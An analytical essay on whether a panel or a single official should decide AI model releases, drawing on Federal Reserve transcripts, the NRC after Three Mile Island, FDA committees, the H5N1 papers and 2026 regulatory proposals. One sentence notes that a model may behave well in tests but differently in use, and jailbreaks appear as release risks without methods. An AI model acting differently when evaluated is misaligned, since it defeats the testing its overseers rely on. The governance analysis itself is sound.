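A panel could make its members more responsible by publishing what each member said. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has tried this. Staff taped its meetings to prepare the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held transcripts going back years. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish them, and soon decided to publish transcripts of future meetings too, after a five-year delay. Researchers could then compare what members said when they thought nobody would read it with what they said once they knew it would be published.

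Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would make the debate sterile. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found some support for this when they coded what members said between 1989 and 1997. Greenspan usually proposed an interest rate and then asked for the others' views, and after 1993 members were less likely to disagree with him aloud.

The formal votes did not change, but the Federal Reserve had published them both before and after 1993, so this can't show what happens when votes become public. Meade and Stasavage also found that members more often disagreed with Greenspan in discussion and then voted for his proposal when the discussion was private. This suggests that a public vote can hide doubts that members express in private. An official who wants an honest count from her advisers may therefore get a better one if the votes stay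 confidential, at least until after the decision.

Publication also made members prepare more. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) uses software to analyse the same transcripts. In the part of the meeting where members chose a policy, the average member spoke 30% more words after 1993 and cited 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seem to have read out prepared remarks instead of arguing with each other.

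Other things changed in those years, and the staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members, who had more to gain from a good reputation, with experienced ones. The newer members used more figures and covered more topics when discussing the state of the economy, but in policy discussions they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

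Hansen and colleagues then measured how often the topics each member raised reappeared in colleagues' later remarks. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially on Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as strong as the harm from conformity. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they measured influence rather than accuracy. Newer members may have gained some of that influence by learning which topics Greenspan liked.

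### Why committees present a united front

In theory, experts who care about their reputations will hide their disagreements even when nobody orders them to. Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, modelled a committee whose members each have private information about a project and want outsiders to think them well informed. Well-informed people tend to reach the same conclusion, so if members disagree in public, outsiders will infer that some of them are poorly informed. Every member therefore gains from appearing united.

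The model also predicts that such a committee will choose the less expected option too often. Outsiders assume that experts would depart from the obvious choice only if they had good information, so departing from it makes the members look knowledgeable. If a company normally releases its AI models, a panel that wants to look expert may therefore hold too many back. If everyone expects a hold, for example because an AI model has reached the Critical level, the panel may be too willing to release it.

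*Markets Assessing Decision Makers and Decision Makers Impressing Markets*, by Renes and Visser, reports a laboratory experiment in which committee members who cared about their reputations made statements that revealed little about their ability. When committees could not make statements, they more often distorted the decision itself to impress. Letting a panel publish an explanation may therefore reduce this distortion, even if the explanation tells outsiders almost nothing.

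*How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) attributes unity at the Federal Reserve to the chair, who has much more influence than the other members over the committee's decisions. If so, reputation may not be the main reason for that unity, and a committee with twelve votes can work much like a single official.

Requiring a committee to publish transcripts can also move the real debate elsewhere. In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) predict that members will settle matters in private beforehand, and they interpret the Federal Reserve's record this way. If an AI company published its safety group's meetings, the members might agree in a chat channel the night before. OpenAI's SSC avoids these problems by keeping its proceedings confidential, but its members also lack the incentive to prepare that publication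 gave the newer members at the Federal Reserve.

### Days for a release, hours for a withdrawal

AI companies work quickly. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. A public committee like the FDA's would struggle to keep up, because US rules normally require at least 15 days' notice of a meeting. An internal panel needs much less time. In experiments, groups needed about as much evidence as individuals before they acted, and the only extra time went to discussion. Panel members can also read draft results while the tests are running.

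Waiting for the panel does little harm compared with a wrong decision. In the earlier example of five reviewers, a false hold is a loss of 1 unit and a false release is a loss of 100. Suppose that a false hold lasts two months, and that the panel needs three days to read, discuss and vote. Delaying every safe model by three days adds just under 0.05 to the panel's expected loss of 0.28 under the four-of-five rule. A single reviewer who decided at once would have an expected loss of 1.19. If a company's schedule has no room for a three-day review, its launch date is probably too early.

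Withdrawing a model is a different decision from releasing one. If users discover a prompt that gets instructions for making a pathogen, every hour of discussion gives more people time to copy them, whereas a mistaken withdrawal can be reversed the next day. If two months offline is a loss of 1 unit, one day is a loss of about a sixtieth of a unit, and severe harm is still a loss of 100. Taking the model offline for a day is therefore worthwhile if the chance of severe harm during that day is above about 1 in 6,000. An engineer on night duty can apply that standard without a committee. She may often be wrong, and her mistakes will hurt customers who rely on the model, but a panel can decide in the morning whether to restore it.

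The argument from speed supports letting one person withdraw a model, but only weakly supports letting one person release it. It doesn't apply once a company has published the model's weights.

### The nuclear commission after Three Mile Island

The United States faced a similar choice after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Five commissioners with equal votes headed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed and inspected reactors. President Carter appointed a separate commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator.

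The Kemeny Commission mainly criticized how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was managed. It found that the commissioners had isolated themselves from licensing and from the running of the agency, and that the agency's offices rarely shared what they knew. In 1977, operators at another plant had mistakenly cut off emergency cooling water. An inspector spent about five months trying to get his superiors to take this seriously, and finally went to two of the commissioners a week before the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

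The inquiry also doubted that five people deciding together could manage an emergency. According to Time's *Energy*, the inquiry found that the NRC had reacted amid uncertainty and taken ill-defined actions. However, some of the worst errors that week came from bad information, which could have led a single administrator to make the same mistakes faster. NRC officials misinterpreted a release of radiation and recommended an immediate evacuation, and others wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble would explode.

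Kemeny's administrator would not have decided everything alone. A part-time committee of outside experts on reactor safety could have raised any safety issue in a licensing case and demanded a formal response. Applicants could have appealed a licensing decision to a board, but nobody could have appealed the board's ruling to the administrator. Licensing a reactor is the nearest equivalent to releasing a model, and even this inquiry left the final licensing decision to a group, so it is a poor precedent for letting a single official decide on releases.

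Carter rejected the idea of a single administrator. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the options in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980). It was as critical of the NRC as Kemeny had been, calling its record slow, indecisive and cautious. The GAO thought one administrator would settle issues faster and measure performance better, but that policy might change abruptly with each new administrator. Five commissioners with staggered five-year terms would change policy more gradually and bring different perspectives to it.

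Three people led the FDA in 2026 alone, which illustrates the danger of abrupt change. Staggered terms offer only partial protection. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed the NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson four years before his term ended.

A single head may also be easier for the industry to influence. According to one analysis of Kemeny's proposal in the NRC's records, companies might find one administrator easier to deal with, but if the administrator made the final licensing decisions, the rules against private contact with one side might keep the companies at a distance.

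Carter instead divided the work. The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) left policy, rules and decisions on individual cases with the full commission, and gave the chairman most of the management. In an emergency at a particular plant, the chairman alone could issue orders and advise the public. He had to follow the commission's policies, keep the other commissioners informed as far as possible, and report fully to them afterwards. The plan also allowed any employee to take a serious safety problem straight to any commissioner, as the inspector had done. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan*, Carter (1980) described the aim as stronger management that kept the advantages of a commission.

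The commissioners disliked the plan. Their chairman told Congress in *Statement of John F. Ahearne* that they expected it to cause friction and distrust and to make the agency worse, although he disagreed with parts of their view.

The friction came three decades later, when Chairman Gregory Jaczko used his emergency powers after the March 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, although no American plant had had an accident. That October his four colleagues, two from each party, complained to the White House that he had withheld information from them and bullied staff, which he denied. The House Oversight Committee (2011), then under Republican control, sided with them and wrote that Congress had never meant one individual to regulate nuclear power. Jaczko announced his resignation the following May.

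The 1980 plan let the chairman declare an emergency himself and set no end date for his emergency powers. An AI company that let one person withdraw a model could avoid part of this dispute by having the withdrawal lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a panel voted to extend it.

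## How far the drug evidence carries over, and designs that combine panel and official

Interest rates and nuclear licensing have supplied some of the evidence on panels and officials, but most of it comes from drugs. It bears on AI only if the two kinds of decision are alike in the ways that matter. The argument from the FDA to AI needs at least five premises:

1. Tests of an AI model give a panel evidence comparable to that from drug trials.
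2. There are enough independent experts to fill the panel.
3. The model stays the same while the panel judges it.
4. The panel can work in public.
5. People can see mistakes afterwards and correct them.

Some findings depend on few of these premises. FDA committee members who heard earlier votes sometimes followed them, and people voting one after another on an AI model would probably do the same, whatever the quality of the tests. The record of whether advisers or officials proved right depends on nearly all the premises, because either side might do better or worse with different evidence.

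*Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of the FDA as a model for AI, draws on interviews with 20 experts and recommends that regulators approve the most capable models before they go on the market. But Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that the conditions for approval regulation exist yet. They define it as a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

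### Drug trials and capability tests

In a drug trial, doctors mostly know which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which has established measurements and statistics. Trials also enrol enough patients to show roughly how often a harm occurs. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

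The same calculation applies to 3,000 failed attempts to jailbreak a model, but the result is much less reassuring. At a success rate just below 1 in 1,000, a million attempts after release would include nearly a thousand successes. Anyone who sees a working jailbreak can copy it, whereas one patient's liver damage does not spread to the next. Attackers also look for methods that testers missed, while later patients roughly resemble those in the trial.

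Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, to the stress tests that regulators run on financial firms. Before the 2008 crisis, those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers may likewise overlook a danger nobody has imagined. Training may also lead a model to behave well in tests but differently in use, a problem that drug trials do not have.

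A capability test is more like a surrogate endpoint than a full trial. In the disputes over eteplirsen and aducanumab, experts had to guess whether a change in a protein would help patients. A panel judging an AI model has to guess whether a high score on a virology exam means that a novice could make a pathogen. The disputed drugs are therefore probably a better guide to AI releases than routine approvals. A company can get closer to a drug trial by randomly assigning novices to work with or without the model. For safety, though, it would have to give them a harmless task, and success at that task would still be only a surrogate for making a pathogen.

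The Ada Lovelace Institute and Carpenter and Ezell agree that nobody can yet measure the risks well, but they draw different conclusions. The Institute wants developers to carry the burden of proof, while Carpenter and Ezell count the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk among the greatest obstacles to an approval system. If dangerous models pass the tests as often as safe ones, a pass doesn't change the odds that a model is dangerous, and a regulator who compares expected losses will approve every model or none. Putting the burden of proof on developers determines which, but it can't make the tests more informative.

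An approval system might still lead to better tests. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a firm has reason to test more when its regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. They also insist that their objections do not prove an FDA for AI impossible. A 1906 law let the US government inspect and remove drugs only after they went on sale. The government began to require review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as the science of drug testing improved. Learning from experience in this way would be much riskier for AI if an early failure were catastrophic.

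### Experts, moving targets and secrecy

Independent experts on frontier models are scarce. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell put the number of government bank examiners at more than 60,000. Still, CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, and a panel needs only a handful of people at a time. The shortage will matter most when members step aside or leave.

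Some panel members will leave for the companies they used to judge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, had 18 writers and advisers, two of whom had moved to Anthropic and OpenAI by the time it came out. This is no evidence that the report is biased, but a panel would recruit from the same small group of people.

The premise that the model stays the same is weaker still. The FDA approves a particular molecule, but users and developers can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell ask when such a change creates a new product that needs its own approval. A panel could partly answer this by listing, when it votes, the changes that would void its verdict, so that the company could not use a vote on one version to release a more capable one.

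The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the FDA's approach fits finished applications better than the general models beneath them. Reviewing applications works for a product that reads X-rays, because a regulator can test its accuracy, but it would miss a person who asks a general chatbot for help with a weapon. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wants one approval for the general model and another for high-risk uses.

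A release decision also comes too late to prevent some harms. A failed drug poses little risk in storage, but thieves can steal an unreleased AI model, and its developer can misuse it. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

The FDA's committees meet in public, but an AI panel can't demonstrate a working jailbreak to an audience. US officials have kept much more secret than the details of attacks. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy 2026) describes how Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency to write the framework for reviewing models before release. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that the government still had not published it. The libertarian Cato Institute complained in July that nobody knew what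 had made certain models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. An agency could keep the details of an attack secret and still publish its standard, the vote and most of its reasons.

Mistakes are hard to see even with drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further. AI incident reporting is newer and has large gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes two incidents in 2026, one involving the software repository RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. On a narrow reading of EU law, a company need not report a breach that causes no physical damage, although the European Commission's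 guidelines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches.

Correcting a mistake can be easier with AI than with drugs. The FDA took three years and nine months to withdraw its approval of bevacizumab for breast cancer, whereas a company can switch off a model on its own computers within hours. If the company has published the model's weights, however, nobody can correct the mistake.

### The H5N1 papers

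In 2011 two research teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The journals *Science* and *Nature* were considering the papers. Publication would be irreversible, and though it might help health officials watch for dangerous mutations, it might also help somebody make a pandemic virus.

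White House security staff raised the alarm, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. The board had no legal authority over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In December 2011 it voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that others would need to repeat the work. Berns and Casadevall (2012) explained in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* that the board judged the possible harm to be unusually large and greater than the benefits.

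The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised versions of both papers. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some corrections. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought Fouchier's mutations did, and that his paper would allow misuse in the near term. So the members disagreed about what the virus could do, not only about how to weigh harms against benefits.

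Since December, the authors had clarified their results, and the board had seen new unpublished data and heard a classified briefing. The restricted release it had first voted for had also turned out to be unworkable. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to pass the missing details to the people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job. We therefore can't tell from the two votes how far members had changed their minds about the danger. An AI company can usually restrict access to a model it hosts, but it should check that a restriction is workable before asking a panel to vote on it.

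Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, wrote to NIH afterwards that its staff had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he complained that the experts who explained how easily others could repeat the work had a stake in the answer because they did similar research themselves. He also objected that nobody from frontline surveillance spoke about whether the data would be useful there. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, though he did not allege a sinister motive.

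NIH denied the charge, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Amy Patterson, the official responsible, said that members had received a draft agenda a week before the meeting and that she could find no comments from Osterholm. She added that surveillance experts had attended and that many members had found the briefing thorough. Both sides had an interest in the dispute. NIH had funded the research it was asking the board to judge, while Osterholm had lost the vote, and his research centre publishes CIDRAP News.

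The arrangement could be a poor one even if everyone acted in good faith. A slanted agenda would push every member the same way, and nobody could tell from the vote count. If the members' errors correlated at 0.5, the 18 members were equivalent to only about 1.9 independent judges. The result also depended on the voting rule, since requiring three quarters of the votes, or 14 of 18, would have stopped the recommendation on Fouchier's paper.

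The board only advised. In April the NIH director and the health secretary accepted its recommendation, as CIDRAP News reported in *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, and both papers appeared within months. No known outbreak has come from either paper, but this is weak evidence that publication was right, because even if publication had created a 2% chance of an outbreak every year, there would be about a 75% chance of seeing none by now.

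Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had served on the board and voted with the minority, drew lessons from the case in *H5N1*. She thought secrecy had damaged the board's credibility because members could not answer inaccurate leaks. She proposed an independent commission with its own staff and budget, which would set its own agenda and limit the role of whichever agency had funded the research. She left open who should be responsible for the final decision.

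### A panel that judges and an official who decides

A company or government could let a panel judge the model and make one official responsible for the decision. The findings on drugs, interest rates and group discussion suggest how to arrange this.

The panel should choose its own witnesses and have the right to order further tests. Otherwise whoever writes the agenda can influence every member at once, as Osterholm believed NIH had done. The panel would need money for staff, and extra tests may delay the release by weeks.

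Before members discuss the model, each should write down the probability that it would cause severe harm with its safeguards in place. Experiments on hidden information support this step, since groups that began with open disagreement found the best answer more often. Written probabilities also give the official more information than votes do. Suppose that a false release is 100 times as bad as a false hold, so the company should release the model only if the chance of severe harm is below about 1%. Five reviewers put the chance at 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8% and 8%. Four of the five would vote for release, which satisfies even a four-of-five rule, but the average estimate is almost 2%. The official should find out what worries the fifth reviewer before deciding. This process takes perhaps a day of careful reading, and members may give vague estimates if they fear that lawyers will one day obtain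 them.

After the discussion, the members each give a second private estimate and all vote simultaneously, and a clerk records the estimates and votes. The FDA's committees discussed more widely after they adopted simultaneous voting, and they may have become more accurate. The official must see the full count, not only which side won. Recorded votes expose members to pressure, so the panel could publish the count with the decision but withhold the names for some years. This would make it harder for outsiders to check whose judgment has been good.

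One named official then decides. She should write down a provisional decision before she sees the panel's vote, so that others can later measure how much the vote influenced her, but she may not sign the final decision until the panel has finished. A similar rule would have stopped Janet Woodcock from deciding on eteplirsen before her staff had finished their review. If the official departs from the panel's advice, she must publish her reasons. Knowing she will have to do this should make her think more carefully.

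If an official must give written reasons only when overruling the panel, agreeing is easier, so a tired or timid official may follow bad advice. Requiring a page of reasons either way would reduce that risk. It would not remove a conflict of interest, since a chief executive can write persuasive reasons for a release she would profit from.

The panel should therefore have a veto, but only over models above a set level of danger, because a veto is less useful when dangerous models are rare. In the earlier example, where 5 models in 100 were dangerous, a veto was worthwhile only if a false release was more than about 17 times as bad as a false hold. That threshold rises to about 89 times if 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and falls to about 2 times if 30 in 100 are. A veto over every minor update would mostly block safe models. But models with Critical abilities are more likely to be dangerous,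 so a veto limited to them could be worthwhile even if a false release were only a few times as bad as a false hold.

The drawbacks are more false holds and disputes about whether a model has reached the level. If the official settles those disputes, she can avoid the veto by ruling that the model falls just short. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object that AI companies now set their own thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed them, which governments no longer allow food or drug makers to do. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds. The panel could then rule on whether a model has crossed one. The veto also works only if the official can't dismiss the panel's members.

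Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, but nobody has tried the whole sequence on AI releases.

### Who would judge and who would decide

Several 2026 proposals respond to a government decision that followed none of these steps. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both models down for everyone. According to Rasser, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary about it. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. The public regained access to Fable 5 on June 30.

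The government had acted within about a day, with the speed that advocates of a single official promise. It may have been right. But it published no finding, and Amazon competes with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether it had stopped a real danger or favoured one company over the other.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory vetting and describes two ways to do it. In one, CAISI would judge each model and also decide whether the developer may release it, which Sexton concedes could let the White House interfere. In the other, the government would license private auditors, as proposed in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary alone would then decide whether to suspend or restrict the model.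 Sexton's main objection is that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it.

Rasser treats evaluating models and having the authority to act on the findings as separate problems, and wants Congress to solve both. A new agency would review models for 30 days before release and could issue a temporary order after a 72-hour emergency review. Its remedies would range from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms and publish written findings, and courts could review its orders. The agency would both evaluate models and decide whether to restrict them, but the government would bear the burden of proof, and a restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. This is the reverse of the Ada Lovelace Institute's rule. Under Rasser's version, an agency with a staff of 30 would probably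 allow releases that nobody had properly examined.

California leaves both jobs largely to the companies. The Carnegie report describes the state's law as trusting developers to manage their risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check the claims. According to Just Security, an online law journal, neither this law nor a similar one in New York lets regulators halt a release. In the same journal, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier models can be verified, reported and independently audited. Such an auditor judges only whether a company has kept within its constraints, so someone else still has to decide whether to release the model.

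OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes giving more of the judging to a government body. CAISI would become the main federal institution for frontier AI safety, and would evaluate models and inform decisions.

Politico published Anthropic's own bill in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would assess the model, but the company would decide whether to release it unless a court intervened. That month, Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations would produce meaningful oversight.

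A court would add independence, since judges don't own shares in the developer or answer to the Commerce Secretary. The difficulty is the standard of proof. If judges took the bill to mean that a catastrophe must be more likely than not, that standard would make sense only if wrongly releasing a model were no worse than wrongly holding one back. If a wrongful release is 100 times as bad, a model with even a 2% chance of causing severe harm should stay off the market, but the government would lose that case under that standard. Courts might read the wording less strictly, but the bill would be safer if it stated a probability.

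| Proposal | Who judges | Who decides | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Regulator, with outside auditors | Regulator | The model waits |
| Sexton, first option | CAISI | CAISI | The model waits |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | Commerce Secretary | The release goes ahead |
| Rasser | New agency, with accredited evaluators | The same agency, subject to the courts | Any restriction lapses |
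| California's law | Developer, with public bodies checking | Developer | The release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without licences | Developer, unless a court blocks the release | The release goes ahead |

Neither Sexton nor Rasser asks for separate estimates or a recorded vote, but either plan could include them. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, several auditors could each estimate the risk of the same model, and the Secretary could publish the estimates along with her reasons.

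Who chose the auditors would matter a great deal. Developers would pay them, and Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps. Suppose a developer may approach five auditors and needs only one favourable report, and each auditor would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will clear it. If all five must report and at least four reports must be favourable, the chance that the model is cleared falls to 0.7%. A government that licenses private auditors should therefore assign them itself and count all their reports.
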